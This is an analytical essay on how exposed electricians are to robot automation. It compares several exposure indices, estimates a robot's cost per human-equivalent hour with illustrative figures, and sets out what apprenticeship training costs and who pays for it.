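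### What the robot ranking assumes

First place for robots sounds alarming until one sees how Sartor and colleagues calculated it. They drew up their list of 16 capabilities from 78 academic, industry and standards documents. It includes grasping, in-hand manipulation, tool use, moving over terrain, and sensing touch and force. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related), and the researchers divided the average rating by four. Finger dexterity therefore scores 1 for in-hand manipulation and 0 for flying or swimming. The rest is arithmetic:

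- An ability's relatedness, *R*, is the sum of its scores for the 16 capabilities.
- An ability's weight in a job is (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7), using O*NET's ratings of how much the job needs the ability and how advanced it has to be.
- The job's raw exposure is the sum of weight × *R* over all abilities, divided by the sum of the weights.
- The final score is the raw exposure minus the average for all 774 occupations, divided by the standard deviation.

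Suppose a job needed only finger dexterity, at importance 4 and level 4, and spatial orientation (knowing where you are relative to the things around you), at importance 2 and level 2. Their *R* values are 4.51 and 11.75. Their weights are 0.457 and 0.114, so finger dexterity gets 80% of the total weight, and the raw exposure is 0.8 × 4.51 + 0.2 × 11.75, or about 5.96.

*R* depends on how many robot capabilities relate to an ability and does not measure how good robots are at it. Spatial orientation has the highest value because so many robot capabilities have something to do with it. Finger dexterity matches in-hand manipulation perfectly but has much weaker links to most other capabilities, so its value is close to the average for all abilities, which is about 4.2. Near vision, which O*NET lists first among electricians' abilities, gets 4.14.

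This helps to explain which jobs rank highest. Pile-driver operators come first, and most of the top 20 drive or steer heavy machines. Hand sewers are in the top five, although soft materials are still among the hardest things for robots to handle. Airline pilots are in the top 20, although aviation rules keep them in the cockpit. Electricians are in neither the top 20 nor the bottom 20. They probably score below their job family's average of +1.12, since machine operators raise that average and the abilities most typical of electricians count for so little.

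The researchers also told the rating model to assume that the robot already has the capability in question. Work on rough ground or with awkward objects therefore raises a job's exposure, even though both have helped keep robots out of the trades. The ranking does give an idea of which jobs robots will affect most if they acquire all of these capabilities.

Another weakness of the formula matters particularly for electricians. It treats each capability separately, so it can't represent a task that needs several at once, such as connecting a socket, which takes sight, touch and fine finger control within a few seconds. When Sartor and colleagues removed touch and force sensing from the list, the average occupation moved by only 0.4 percentile points, the smallest change for any capability. That is hard to reconcile with the experience of seating a wire by feel. The change was small partly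 because similar capabilities remain on the list when one is removed. Removing all four manipulation capabilities together had 2.5 times the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### Where the robot has to work

Anthropic's researchers started from tasks and asked whether a robot that somebody has already demonstrated could do each one. According to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the study, physical tasks take up 46% of American working time. Robots can do 74% of that work in some setting, which comes to 34% of all working time. The researchers distinguished four levels:

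- No robot can do the task, even in a highly controlled place. This covers the remaining 12% of working time.
- A robot can do it, but only in a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line.
- A robot can do it in a reasonably orderly place, such as a warehouse.
- A robot can do it in an unpredictable place, such as a public road.

The last three levels make up the 34%, and most of that is work robots can do only in limited settings. For the trades, the level of a task matters more than the total share. A carmaker can rebuild its line around a robot because thousands of similar cars will pass along it, but nobody will rebuild a bungalow so that a robot can replace one socket. If robots can do an electrical task only at the assembly-line level, electricians lose it only when the work moves into a factory or the site becomes much more like one.

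General repair jobs rank low in Anthropic's study because today's robots can do little of the work, even in highly controlled places. Sartor and colleagues, by contrast, give installation and repair a score of +0.92, not far behind construction. Both results can be right because repair uses many abilities that robot makers are trying to reproduce but haven't yet reproduced.

An electrician who traces faults in old houses does work closer to general repair than one who wires new blocks of flats. O*NET and the Bureau of Labor Statistics both treat them as one occupation, so an index built on either source gives them the same score. That score is an average of jobs that robots will probably affect at quite different times.

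Scores for individual tasks also miss some of the difficulty of automating a whole job. Choi gives the example of welding, where a robot with cameras and AI can weld, but somebody still has to move the large parts, climb the ladder and check the quality. Packing jobs leave much less for people to do, since robots can do 97% of the work. Anthropic's main score also leaves out cost. With cost included, robots were competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks.

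### Automatable in principle

Schaal wanted an index that didn't depend on current technology at all. An AI model rated the 19,000 O*NET tasks on four traits:

- Performance variance is how much people differ at the task. Schaal uses it to stand in for evolution: abilities that evolved late, such as mathematics, vary widely between people, whereas movement and touch vary little. High variance therefore suggests that a task is easier for AI, as Moravec's paradox implies.
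- Data abundance is how much digital training data exists.
- Tacit knowledge is how much of the skill people can't put into words, which is Polanyi's paradox.
- The algorithmic efficiency gap is how much better the brain's evolved design suits the task than a neural network does.

Schaal ranks management, science and engineering jobs as the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least. Sartor and colleagues put construction at the opposite end, although neither index measures exposure to today's machines. Sartor and colleagues assume that robots will acquire the skills they lack and ask where those skills would be used, while Schaal asks which skills are likely to be hard for AI to acquire. Schaal's question probably matters more to someone choosing a career, but the answer is more speculative.

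Schaal argues that the predictions "may remain stable as AI advances". This claim is least convincing for data abundance, because companies can make more data. If handwork is hard for robots because they have too few examples to learn from, then the trades score low partly because few recordings existed in 2025, and their score should rise as robot companies collect more.

Performance variance is also hard to rate for the trades. People differ little in how well they grip a wire but a lot in how well they trace a fault or wire a panel, so a rater who thinks of the movement will give a low score and one who thinks of the trade will give a high one. Much of an apprenticeship turns common abilities into uncommon ones, and it isn't obvious which kind an automation index should rate.

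### Language models as raters

Schaal used language models as raters, as did Sartor and colleagues, so the reliability of those ratings matters. The ratings are consistent. Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with an index that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) made with GPT-4 and human raters, despite a very different prompt, and scores from different reasoning models correlate with each other at above 0.8. Older methods agreed much less. Schaal cites a correlation of 0.31 between an index based on patents and one based on AI benchmarks.

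Sartor and colleagues repeated their ratings with a second model. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately on single pairs of capability and ability (0.81) but almost perfectly on occupations (0.98), because the differences largely cancelled out. The choice of model is therefore unlikely to explain construction's first place. The ranking could still be wrong, because language models learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes about what a roofer does.

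In a small check against people, seven raters scored 50 of the 832 pairs, and the model matched the order of their ratings better than the level. Sartor and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the scores as a ranking, not as an amount of exposure. Read that way, construction's +1.12 places it ahead of the other families but doesn't show what share of construction work robots might do.

### Exposed jobs over the past 50 years

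Exposure scores have some connection to what later happened to workers. Anthropic's researchers looked back over 50 years and found that wages and employment fell more in jobs with high exposure to robots than in others.

The finding is suggestive, but other causes are hard to rule out. The exposed workers were more likely to be men, less educated and lower paid. Import competition and the decline of unions hit many of the same people over the same decades. The researchers also rated jobs by what robots can do now, and engineers may have put most effort into robots for industries already under pressure to cut labour costs.

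Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) have stronger causal evidence, because they compared local labour markets that had more industrial robots with those that had fewer. In Schaal's summary, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Their results support the view that robots can harm workers who do similar tasks, but we can infer little about electricians from them, because the robots of those decades worked mostly in factories. No comparable record exists of what happens to a building trade once a capable robot arrives.

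Anthropic also estimated that, in an average year, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't do. Because the 2% applies to the work that remains, the yearly gain shrinks over time. Robots can't yet do 26% of physical work. At this pace, they would gain about half a percentage point next year and take about 34 years to halve the remainder, which includes much of general repair work.

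This is a historical average, and the future pace could be faster or slower. Most of those years came before robot foundation models, and in 2026 robots learned to drive screws and plug in cables with very little practice, so the pace may already have risen. But engineers have presumably automated many of the easier tasks first, and the remaining ones may take longer. The average also doesn't show whether robots will learn to pull cable before or after they learn to, say, change a bandage.

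### Frey and Osborne's estimate of 2013

The most famous exposure estimate comes from *The Future of Employment*, which is older than all of these. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, circulated the paper in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2017. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained an algorithm to extend those labels to 702 occupations. The algorithm used nine O*NET measures of perception and manipulation, creativity, and social skill, which they expected to be difficult for computers.

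Finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces were among the nine job characteristics Frey and Osborne used to estimate the probability of computerisation, which lowered the estimate for electricians. They gave electricians a 15% probability, compared with 35% for plumbers, 72% for carpenters and 94% for accountants. They put 47% of American jobs at high risk, meaning a probability above 70%, and suggested that these jobs might become automatable in perhaps a decade or two.

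American employers have more people on their payrolls than in 2013, and people still do the great majority of carpentry. Frey and Osborne also found that low-paid jobs were the most at risk, but after the pandemic employers competed hardest for low-paid workers. Schaal reviews research by Autor and colleagues, which found that the resulting pay rises undid about a third of the growth in wage inequality over the previous four decades.

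Frey and Osborne estimated what would become technically possible and declined to predict how many jobs would disappear. Two decades from 2013 also don't end until 2033. But even their estimate of what is possible has held up only in part. They treated originality as a barrier to automation, whereas Schaal's index gives management and science jobs the highest exposure. Schaal finds no positive relationship between the newer indices and those from before large language models, so a job that looked safe in the earlier rankings was no more likely to look safe in the later ones.

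The low figure for electricians has held up so far because robots still struggle with fine handwork in cramped spaces, which is roughly the reason Frey and Osborne gave. The figure for carpenters, who also work with their hands in irregular buildings, looks much too high for the first 13 years.

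## What a robot's hour costs compared with an electrician's

A contractor who could buy a robot that fits sockets would still want to know whether it does so for less than an electrician. Even a robot with a low purchase price can cost more per socket than an electrician if it works slowly, stands idle or needs somebody to watch it.

### The formula

Robots differ in speed, so a plain hourly cost misleads. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a skilled person finishes in one hour, and a robot's cost for that amount of work is

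cost per human-equivalent hour = (*P* + *U* + *S*) ÷ (*H* × *v* × *f*)

- *P* is the yearly cost of buying the robot and fitting it into the workplace, spread over the years it stays in use.
- *U* is yearly upkeep, such as repairs, spare parts and power.
- *S* is what the employer pays people each year to supervise the robot.
- *H* is the number of hours the robot works in a year.
- *v* is its speed relative to a skilled person, so 1 means the same speed.
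- *f* is the share of the work it finishes without help.

The three factors in the denominator are multiplied together, so moderate weaknesses compound. A robot that works at half a human's speed and finishes half its work without help does 15 minutes of human work in an hour.

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts rapid change from new technologies, proposes nearly the inverse measure, tasks per hour per dollar. It compares this to measuring light bulbs in lumens, because the measure lets people track a technology's progress even as the machines change.

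### What an electrician's hour costs

The robot has to cost less per hour than the electrician's loaded labour cost, which is the wage plus benefits, payroll taxes and compulsory insurance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of American electricians at $62,350 a year in May 2024, or about $30 an hour. In the Bureau's figures for private employers, these additions make up about 30% of the cost of employing someone, so a $30 wage implies a loaded cost of roughly $43. Pay has risen since then, and $45 is a reasonable round figure for late 2026. An apprentice costs less, and a union electrician in a big city can cost much more.

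Householders pay far more than $45 for an hour of an electrician's time because the bill also covers the van, the drive, the office and the contractor's profit. Replacing the electrician with a robot would save less than the bill suggests, because the contractor would still have to pay for the van, the drive and the office.

### An illustrative robot

Suppose that a robot and its installation cost $30,000 a year, upkeep costs another $20,000 a year, and a shared supervisor costs $15 for each hour the robot runs. The robot works 2,000 hours a year, about the same as a full-time employee, and we assume for now that it finishes every task without help. These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The supervisor costs $30,000 over the year, which brings the total to $80,000.

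If the robot works at a quarter of human speed, its 2,000 hours produce 500 hours of human work, at $160 each. At full human speed, it costs $40 an hour, slightly less than the electrician. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Robot | Yearly cost | Human-equivalent hours | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter speed, 2,000 hours | $80,000 | 500 | $160 |
| Full speed, 2,000 hours | $80,000 | 2,000 | $40 |
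| Quarter speed, machine and installation free | $50,000 | 500 | $100 |
| Quarter speed, 20% of work needs help | $80,000 | 400 | $200 |
| Quarter speed, 6,000 hours | $140,000 | 1,500 | $93 |
| Full speed, 6,000 hours | $140,000 | 6,000 | $23 |
| Quarter speed, 500 hours | $57,500 | 125 | $460 |

A robot working at a quarter of human speed can't compete with an electrician on cost, even if the robot itself is free. Upkeep and supervision alone cost $100 for each human-equivalent hour, more than twice as much as the electrician.

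Running the robot for longer hours spreads its purchase price and upkeep over more work. Three shifts instead of one bring the slow robot's cost down from $160 to $93. But the supervisor's pay rises with the hours, so the cost at quarter speed can't fall below $60, which is the supervisor's $15 divided by a quarter. The table also holds upkeep at $20,000 when the robot does three times as much work. If wear tripled the upkeep too, the cost would be $120 instead of $93.

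Idle time raises a robot's hourly cost more than night shifts lower it. A contractor with only 500 hours of suitable work a year pays $460 per human-equivalent hour if the robot works at a quarter of an electrician's speed, and $115 even if it works at full speed. A robot that does only one electrical task is at serious risk of sitting idle, since roughing in lasts only a few weeks on a given building before the walls are closed.

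### How many robots one electrician can watch

The calculation depends on the figure of $15 an hour for supervising each robot. If the supervisor is an electrician who costs $45 an hour, one electrician must watch three robots. Three robots working at a quarter of an electrician's speed do three-quarters of one electrician's work, so the electrician could do more by working directly, even if the robots cost nothing.

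Robots save an electrician's time only if the number of robots each person watches, multiplied by their speed relative to a human's and by the share of work they finish, is more than one. That takes at least five robots per person at a quarter of human speed, and at least eleven at a tenth. The alternative is to use a cheaper supervisor, such as a helper or a remote operator who looks after robots on several sites.

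Reliability therefore lowers the cost, because robots that rarely fail finish a larger share of their work and one person can supervise more of them. It also helps if a robot can recognise what it can't do, as Amazon's Vulcan does when it asks a person to take over an item. A robot that fails unpredictably and can't detect its failures needs constant supervision, so it may save no labour.

### What the machines cost

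Robots have become cheap compared with the other costs of deploying them. The average price of an industrial robot fell from about $46,000 in 2010 to $23,000 in 2022, according to *Robotics’ Missing Piece* by Emergence Capital, a venture capital firm with a stake in Physical Intelligence. *Robotics Needs Fewer Roboticists*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that capable research-grade arms now cost a fraction of the price of well-known models such as the Franka and the UR5e.

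Humanoid prices have fallen faster. RethinkX cites industry reports that one major maker's average price dropped from about $85,000 in 2023 to roughly $25,000 in 2025. Those averages don't show how much of the drop came from models getting cheaper and how much from the maker selling a smaller, simpler one. Sales are also low. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote in November that a Tesla production line designed for a million humanoids a year would match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days, which puts those sales below about 8,200. In *Physical AI*, Palihapitiya (2026) contrasts this with sales of machines built for a single job, which already bring in billions of dollars. Symbotic's warehouse systems brought in about $2.8 billion in the year to September.

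If a $25,000 humanoid lasts three years, it costs about $8,300 a year. Using that figure instead of $30,000 in the example lowers the quarter-speed cost from $160 to $117. This assumes that fitting the robot into the workplace costs nothing, since the main selling point of a humanoid is that it should be able to use the doors, ladders and tools that people use.

### Integration

Integration cost is the cost of fitting a robot into a workplace, including set-up, programming, safety measures and changes to the work around it. In factories it usually exceeds the price of the robot. Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?* estimates the integrator's fee at four to six times the robot's initial cost. Inbolt has a reason to stress this expense, since it sells robot guidance systems meant to reduce it, but Emergence Capital similarly describes a $25,000 arm that became a six-figure deployment. Emergence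 adds that hardware got cheaper but integration did not.

These figures make the illustrative $30,000 a year look realistic. A $25,000 arm plus integration at five times that price costs $150,000, or $30,000 a year over five years. The price of the arm itself matters little. If the arm were free, the quarter-speed cost would fall only from $160 to $150.

*The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022), by Suzanne Berger and Ben Armstrong of MIT's Industrial Performance Center, contrasts the popular story of robots displacing much of the workforce with conditions at most American manufacturing plants, particularly in small and medium firms. At a conference covered by MIT Sloan, Armstrong said that slightly less than 10% of American manufacturers had industrial robots. The reasons included high integration costs, design limitations and workforce challenges.

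Large manufacturing plants are much more likely to have robots than small ones. The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought* reports robots in 1.6% of plants with five workers or fewer and in 41% of those with a thousand or more. A separate survey of firms found the same pattern. The essay attributes it to the fixed cost of integration, which a large plant can spread over many more parts than a small one can. Plants of different sizes also make different things, so size may not be the only cause. But the explanation fits the arithmetic above, and many electrical contractors are closer in size to the small plants than to the large ones.

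Fixed costs are harder to recover on a building site than even in a small factory. A factory pays for integration once and then makes the same part for years, while a contractor has to pay part of that cost again for every new building. Suppose bringing in a robot, mapping the rooms and making the area safe takes an electrician eight hours, or $360. In a block of 400 new flats, that is 90 cents a flat. For one dead socket in an old house, it is probably more than the whole repair would cost. Renting would spread the robot's purchase price over many contractors, as tool-hire firms already do with expensive equipment, but each job would still need the eight hours of setup.

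New software is the best reason to expect integration to get cheaper. Emergence Capital, an investor in Physical Intelligence, says that systems built on the company's models take days to set up instead of months, though this claim is about deployments in general, not wiring. If integration costs fell from five times the price of the arm to the same as its price, the illustrative robot would cost $120 per human-equivalent hour at quarter speed and $30 at full speed. That improvement would matter more than any likely change in the price of arms.

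### Speeds, hours and lifetimes

The example assumes that the robot works at a quarter of a person's speed, which is within Epoch AI's range of three to ten times slower. Across that range, the robot would cost between $120 and $400 per human-equivalent hour. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in robotics, writes that today's models seldom complete each repetition of a task in the time customers allow. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that even a robot that has proved reliable must get through enough work to justify its cost.

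The optimists' strongest numbers are for the hours a robot can work. RethinkX expects a humanoid to be productive for about 7,000 hours a year, and assumes a financial life of only three years because it expects early models to become obsolete quickly. Over the resulting total of roughly 20,000 hours, a $25,000 robot costs $1.25 an hour to buy. In another article, RethinkX calculates a cost of 25 cents an hour for a $10,000 robot that works 22 hours a day for five years.

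The robot's purchase price, spread over about 40,000 hours of work, does come to 25 cents an hour, but that leaves out upkeep and supervision. Adding the illustrative costs for both brings the total to nearly $18 an hour. If the robot works at a quarter of human speed, that is about $71 for each human-equivalent hour, almost 300 times the 25-cent figure. The think tank's own measure, tasks per hour per dollar, would reflect the difference.

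The bigger uncertainty is whether the robot needs a supervisor. A $25,000 humanoid that works 7,000 hours a year at a quarter of human speed costs about $76 per human-equivalent hour with a supervisor at $15 per robot-hour, and about $16 without one. An unsupervised robot could therefore be slow and still cost much less than an electrician. But nobody has shown a robot doing electrical work unsupervised, and few building sites or homes would allow work for 7,000 hours a year, which is more than 19 hours every day.

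### Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

Anthropic's researchers made a similar comparison for the entire American economy in their September study, whose exposure index appears in the previous section. According to Nakamura (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese article on the study, the researchers estimated what a robot would cost to buy, install, maintain, power and supervise for each kind of work. They then compared the yearly cost of doing the same amount of work with robots and with people.

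Robots could do tasks that fill 34% of working time, at least in some settings, but were cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. Packing was among the few kinds of work where they could compete on cost. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, the cost-competitive share will take around 40 years to reach 10%.

최 reports that automating a weld, along with the lifting, climbing and checking around it, would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Each extra task may need another machine, which stands idle while the others work, so the employer may have to pay for several robots to replace one person.

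In 2015, by contrast, the consultancy BCG estimated that a human welder cost around $25 an hour including benefits and a welding robot around $8, with installation and maintenance spread over five years. BCG was comparing the welding itself, typically in a factory where parts arrive in the right position, while the fivefold figure includes the work around the weld. A robot can therefore cost less than a person for the weld alone but much more for the whole job. Electricians' work resembles the second case, because the two minutes at the terminal depend on somebody having found the box, cleared the way to it and switched off the circuit.

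Robots would have to become much cheaper to compete with people for most of the work they could do. According to 최, the study found that a further 20% fall in price would raise the share of working time in which robots are competitive only from 0.3% to 0.8%. Palihapitiya reports that reaching 10% would take a fall in costs of about 70%, which would make robots competitive wherever they now cost up to 3.3 times as much as people. Robots could fill 34% of working time, so for about 24 percentage points of that they must cost more than 3.3 times as much as human labour. Robots might take on much more work after several price cuts in a row, but not after one modest cut.

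The estimates are less precise than their one decimal place suggests. Nakamura points out that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped judge the tasks, working times, capabilities and costs, and that some capabilities were inferred from similar tasks. Nobody measured these costs in workplaces. The study also holds wages and the content of jobs fixed, but an employer can redesign the job, for example by having parts wired in a factory, so the robot has less to do.

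### Testing the 40-year figure

The 40 years follow almost directly from the size of the fall in cost and its annual rate. A cost that falls by a fraction *r* each year takes ln(*k*) ÷ −ln(1 − *r*) years to reach 1/*k* of its starting value, so a 70% fall at 3% a year takes 39.5 years. Closing a fivefold gap like the one in welding takes 53 years at the same rate. The time depends heavily on the rate, as the table shows.

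| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Years to fall by 70% | Years to fall fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Past trend in Anthropic's study | 40 | 53 |
| 5.6% | Average industrial robot price, 2010 to 2022 (Emergence Capital) | 21 | 28 |
| 9% | Forecast for robot welding, 2015 (BCG) | 13 | 17 |
| 13% | Slightly more than four times the past trend | 9 | 12 |
| 30% | An assumption | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 46% | One maker's average humanoid price, 2023 to 2025 (RethinkX) | 2 | 2.6 |

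Several sources show robot prices falling by more than 3% a year. A drop from $46,000 to $23,000 in 12 years is a fall of 5.6% a year, and the consultancy EY also reports that the average price of an industrial robot halved over about a decade, or nearly 7% a year. At these rates, Anthropic's 10% would be reached in roughly 17 to 21 years.

The lower figure may still be closer to what employers experience, since they pay for much more than the robot. If integration costs five times as much as the arm and never gets cheaper, a 5.6% fall in the arm's price cuts the total cost of installation by less than 1% in the first year. On that assumption, 3% is a fairly generous estimate of how fast the total cost falls each year, and the rows at the bottom of the table apply only to the arm, which is the cheapest part.

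A single price trend for all robots also hides large differences. *Robots and Employment* used Japanese shipment records from 1978 to 2017 and found that price trends differed between applications, such as welding and parts assembly. Nobody has a comparable price history for robots that wire buildings, because hardly any have been on sale.

Falling robot prices were evidently not enough for firms that lacked the volume to pay for integration. BCG expected the cost of a robot's hour to fall from $8 to as little as $2 by about 2030, and expected robots' performance for the price to keep improving steadily. Robot prices did keep falling, about as fast as before. Yet seven years after the forecast, more than 90% of American manufacturers had no industrial robots, even though BCG had already put a robot's cost at a third of a human welder's.

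### The case that costs will fall faster

The most obvious argument that costs will fall faster is that humanoid makers are only beginning to produce at scale. RethinkX cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the cost of manufacturing humanoids fell by around 40% in a single year. Emergence Capital adds that the electric vehicle industry spent two decades making motors, batteries and sensors cheaper, and that robot makers can now buy from the same suppliers. Robotics startups also raised a record $33 billion in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures cited by Palihapitiya. That money pays for factories and engineers, but it shows what investors expect rather than what robots will cost.

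A better argument is that the formula's denominator can grow. The past trend describes only prices, but a robot that doubles its speed halves its cost per human-equivalent hour even if its price stays the same. Palihapitiya makes this point about Anthropic's estimate, which measures cost per unit of work and therefore falls when robots get faster or need less help. In the illustrative example, going from quarter speed to full speed lowers the cost from $160 to $40, the same reduction as 46 years of prices falling 3% a year.

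Some gains of this size have already happened in laboratories. Practice cut the time Physical Intelligence's robot needed for each successful screw by about 88%. The robot maker Figure says that adding videos of people to the training raised the share of tasks its robot fully finished from 9% to 56% in 30 homes it had never seen. If the robot's costs stayed the same, that would cut the cost of each finished task to about a sixth. Software improvements can also reach robots already in use, while a lower purchase price helps only new buyers.

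These gains are real, but they can't be extrapolated the way a price trend can. Speed can rise quickly from a low base and then slow down near the limits of the hardware, and a robot working among people has to move carefully for their safety. Figure's robot finishes 56% of household tasks, so it has less than a twofold gain left in that factor. The remaining 44% is far too many for the supervisor in the example to handle on the side. Once a maker reaches full speed and high reliability, further savings could depend on the old, slow decline in prices, though the robot might already be cheap enough by then.

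If the cost of an electrician rises 1% a year faster than other prices while robot costs fall 3% a year, a fivefold cost gap closes in about 40 years instead of 53. A shortage of electricians that raises wages could therefore make robots worth buying sooner, although the effect is small compared with that of a change in speed.

In Anthropic's fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times faster than in the past and robots reach 10% of American work around 2040, according to Palihapitiya. That implies costs fall by about 8% a year on average. My reading of the evidence would be wrong if robots that finish nearly all their work at close to human speed appeared in the next few years. Laboratory gains make that possible, but deployments so far don't suggest it.

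The 10% would also consist mostly of other people's work. Palihapitiya notes that about two-thirds of the work robots can do today is in places built for them, where machines made for one job fit best. Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, who now runs an industrial AI company, sees humanoids as suited to "low-scale tasks in human environments", such as repairing a dead socket in an old house. Fixed costs matter most in jobs like this, and nobody can yet put a number on *v* or *f* for them. No robot can trace faults in old wiring, so there is no robot price to compare with an electrician's.

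## The cost of training an electrician and of training a robot

The robot's hourly cost in the previous section left out the cost of training it. Training an electrician also costs money.

### How apprentices learn the trade

In the union system, the electricians' union and a contractors' association, NECA, support more than 300 local training centres. The centres choose apprentices, teach their classes and place them with contractors, who employ and pay them. A typical programme consists of 8,000 hours of paid work plus several hundred hours of classes, according to the *Case Study* of this system by the think tank American Compass.

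Non-union contractors run similar programmes. Those of Independent Electrical Contractors, a trade association, last four years, according to its testimony to Congress in *Written Statement of Natasha Sherwood* (Sherwood, 2026). Federal guidance recommends at least 144 hours of classes for every 2,000 hours of work, so an apprentice who takes the minimum spends about 93% of the training time on the job. About 135,000 people in the United States are now training as electricians in union or non-union programmes.

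Both systems use online classes and simulators, but Sherwood told Congress that "no amount of technology replaces real-world experience". An electrician working beside the apprentice does most of the teaching, so the training is hard to speed up.

### What an apprenticeship costs and who pays

The apprentice's pay is the largest cost. The U.S. Department of Commerce studied a sample of firms in various industries and found that total costs ranged from under $25,000 to $250,000 per apprentice, mostly because pay and programme length varied. Independent Electrical Contractors puts an apprentice's starting wage at about half of a qualified electrician's. Benefits can double the hourly cost. On the 2025 union scale in New York, a first-year apprentice earns about $18.50 an hour but costs the employer roughly $37 to $39 (Joint Industry Board of the Electrical Industry, 2025).

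Union contractors also pay for the classes, usually through a contribution to a local training fund for each hour their electricians work. NECA's *Develop The Next Generation of Electricians* puts its members' contributions at about $300 million a year. Divided among the 41,000 apprentices learning to wire buildings in the union system in 2025, that would be about $7,300 each, but the true figure is lower because the money also trains line workers and other trades. Apprentices generally pay no tuition but buy books and tools. Governments contribute little. Texas spent about $707 per apprentice in 2024, or $4 for each hour of class, according to the Texas Workforce Commission's *Apprenticeship Related Instruction Cost Study* (2025). Electricians made up 59% of the apprentices the state supported.

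These figures overstate the employer's net cost, because apprentices do useful work while they learn. Kuehn, Mills De La Rosa and colleagues surveyed 68 American employers for *Do Employers Earn Positive Returns to Investments in Apprenticeship?* (2022). Apart from pay, the average programme cost about $17,400 per apprentice over two years, including $11,000 for work that mentors didn't get done while teaching. Thirteen employers reported no such loss. The largest loss was $83,735, at an employer whose mentor spent 40 hours a week with the apprentice at half the usual productivity.

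The same team's summary, Mills De La Rosa, Kuehn and colleagues (2022), reports that the typical employer did not recover its costs during the programme but would eventually gain $1.44 for each dollar spent. Only two of the 68 employers were in construction, and much of the gain is a projection for the five years after training. A U.S. Department of Labor review in April 2026 still described information on employers' returns as scarce.

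Researchers interviewed 101 employers of electrical apprentices in England and calculated the firm's gain or loss over four years, depending on how much it charges customers for an apprentice's time. Voltimum's *Despite increasing challenges, apprenticeships still a worthwhile investment* (2025) gives the net benefit as £51,292 at high rates, £26,580 at medium rates and £97 at low rates. At low and medium rates, apprentices only begin to make money for the firm in their third year. The benefit at low rates was more than £11,000 in 2019. The training partnership that published the figures wants firms to take on apprentices, so it probably did not exaggerate the fall at low rates.

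### How many apprentices finish

Published completion rates for apprentices range from under 35% to about 68%, largely because they count different people over different periods. Completion is comparatively high in the union system, where the national training body reported that 32% of apprentices learning to wire buildings don't finish (Rege, Vestal and colleagues, 2024, *Inside Wireman Apprentice Retention Study*). American Institutes for Research's *Improving Apprenticeship Completion Rates* notes that the Department of Labor put completion across all trades below 35% in 2021. Kuehn and colleagues calculated 51% for apprentices in all trades who registered between 2015 and 2018 and were due to finish by 2020.

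Texas reports that 89% of its apprentices completed their training in 2024, but most of them had finished only one year of it. If 89% passed every year, about 64% would get through four years. *Registered Apprenticeship Programs*, an older report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that 47% of apprentices completed programmes run jointly by unions and employers, compared with 30% in programmes run by employers alone. Unions may attract more committed applicants, so better training may not explain the whole gap.

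Rege and colleagues surveyed 2,011 current union apprentices and 149 who had left, most of them in their first or second year. Low pay was the main reason the leavers gave. Only 49% of the leavers had a supportive mentor on the job, compared with 76% of current apprentices. The sample of leavers is small, but early departures hurt employers, who lose these apprentices before they become productive.

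### Becker's account of who pays for training

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of training costs in the 1960s. He distinguished specific training, which makes a worker more productive only with the present employer, from general training, which makes the worker more productive everywhere. An electrician's training is almost entirely general, because contractors in the same area follow much the same electrical code. Once the apprentice qualifies, rival contractors will offer a wage that reflects the new skill. An employer who paid for the training must then match that wage or lose the electrician, and either way can't recover the cost. Becker concluded that trainees pay for general training, usually by accepting a wage below the value of their work while they train.

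This doesn't necessarily lead to too little training. If apprentices could live on a low enough wage, employers would have no reason to limit their numbers. But apprentices have rent to pay and can't easily borrow against their future wages. More than 40% of the current apprentices in the union survey said their wages were low and that they had little or no savings. Employers who pay them more bear some of the cost of general training and risk losing that money if the electrician leaves. *Do firms benefit from apprenticeship investments?* lists fear of this loss among the reasons firms expect weak returns, and notes that most firms in advanced economies don't offer apprenticeships.

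Workers capture much of the gain from apprenticeship. *Registered Apprenticeship in Construction Built to Last* (2022) cites a 2012 estimate that people who completed an apprenticeship in any trade earned $240,000 more over their working lives than similar people who never started one.

There are far more applicants than places. According to American Compass, the union system received more than 137,000 applications for training in building wiring in 2025 and took on about 14,000 new apprentices, though some people may have applied more than once. In England, more than 26,000 people enrolled in government-funded classroom courses in electrical work in 2024/25, but fewer than one in five such learners go on to an apprenticeship or a skilled job. Electrical Times' *Electrical skills gap deepens as apprenticeship starts fall despite surging demand* reported those figures from the contractors'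 association ECA. Becker's account explains why there can be a shortage of electricians even when many people want to become one.

The union training funds solve part of the problem. Every participating contractor pays into them for each hour worked, so one that hires a newly qualified electrician from another has already helped pay for the training. Brookings' *Building an Evidence Base for Apprenticeships* (2026) draws on Swiss and German research to propose instead that programmes be designed so that employers break even before the apprentice finishes and lose no money if the electrician then leaves.

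Employers' fear of losing apprentices may also be exaggerated. In Kuehn and colleagues' survey, about nine in ten apprentices who completed their training stayed with their employer. But the survey took place soon after the training ended, and the employers surveyed were probably more successful than most.

### Training cost per hour, and the years of delay

Suppose training an electrician costs $100,000 more than the apprentice's work is worth. This assumption is deliberately high, since the British figures show no net loss, and the non-wage costs in Kuehn and colleagues' study come to about $34,000 when extended to four years. An electrician who works 1,800 hours a year for 30 years will work 54,000 hours, so the training adds about $1.85 to the cost of each hour.

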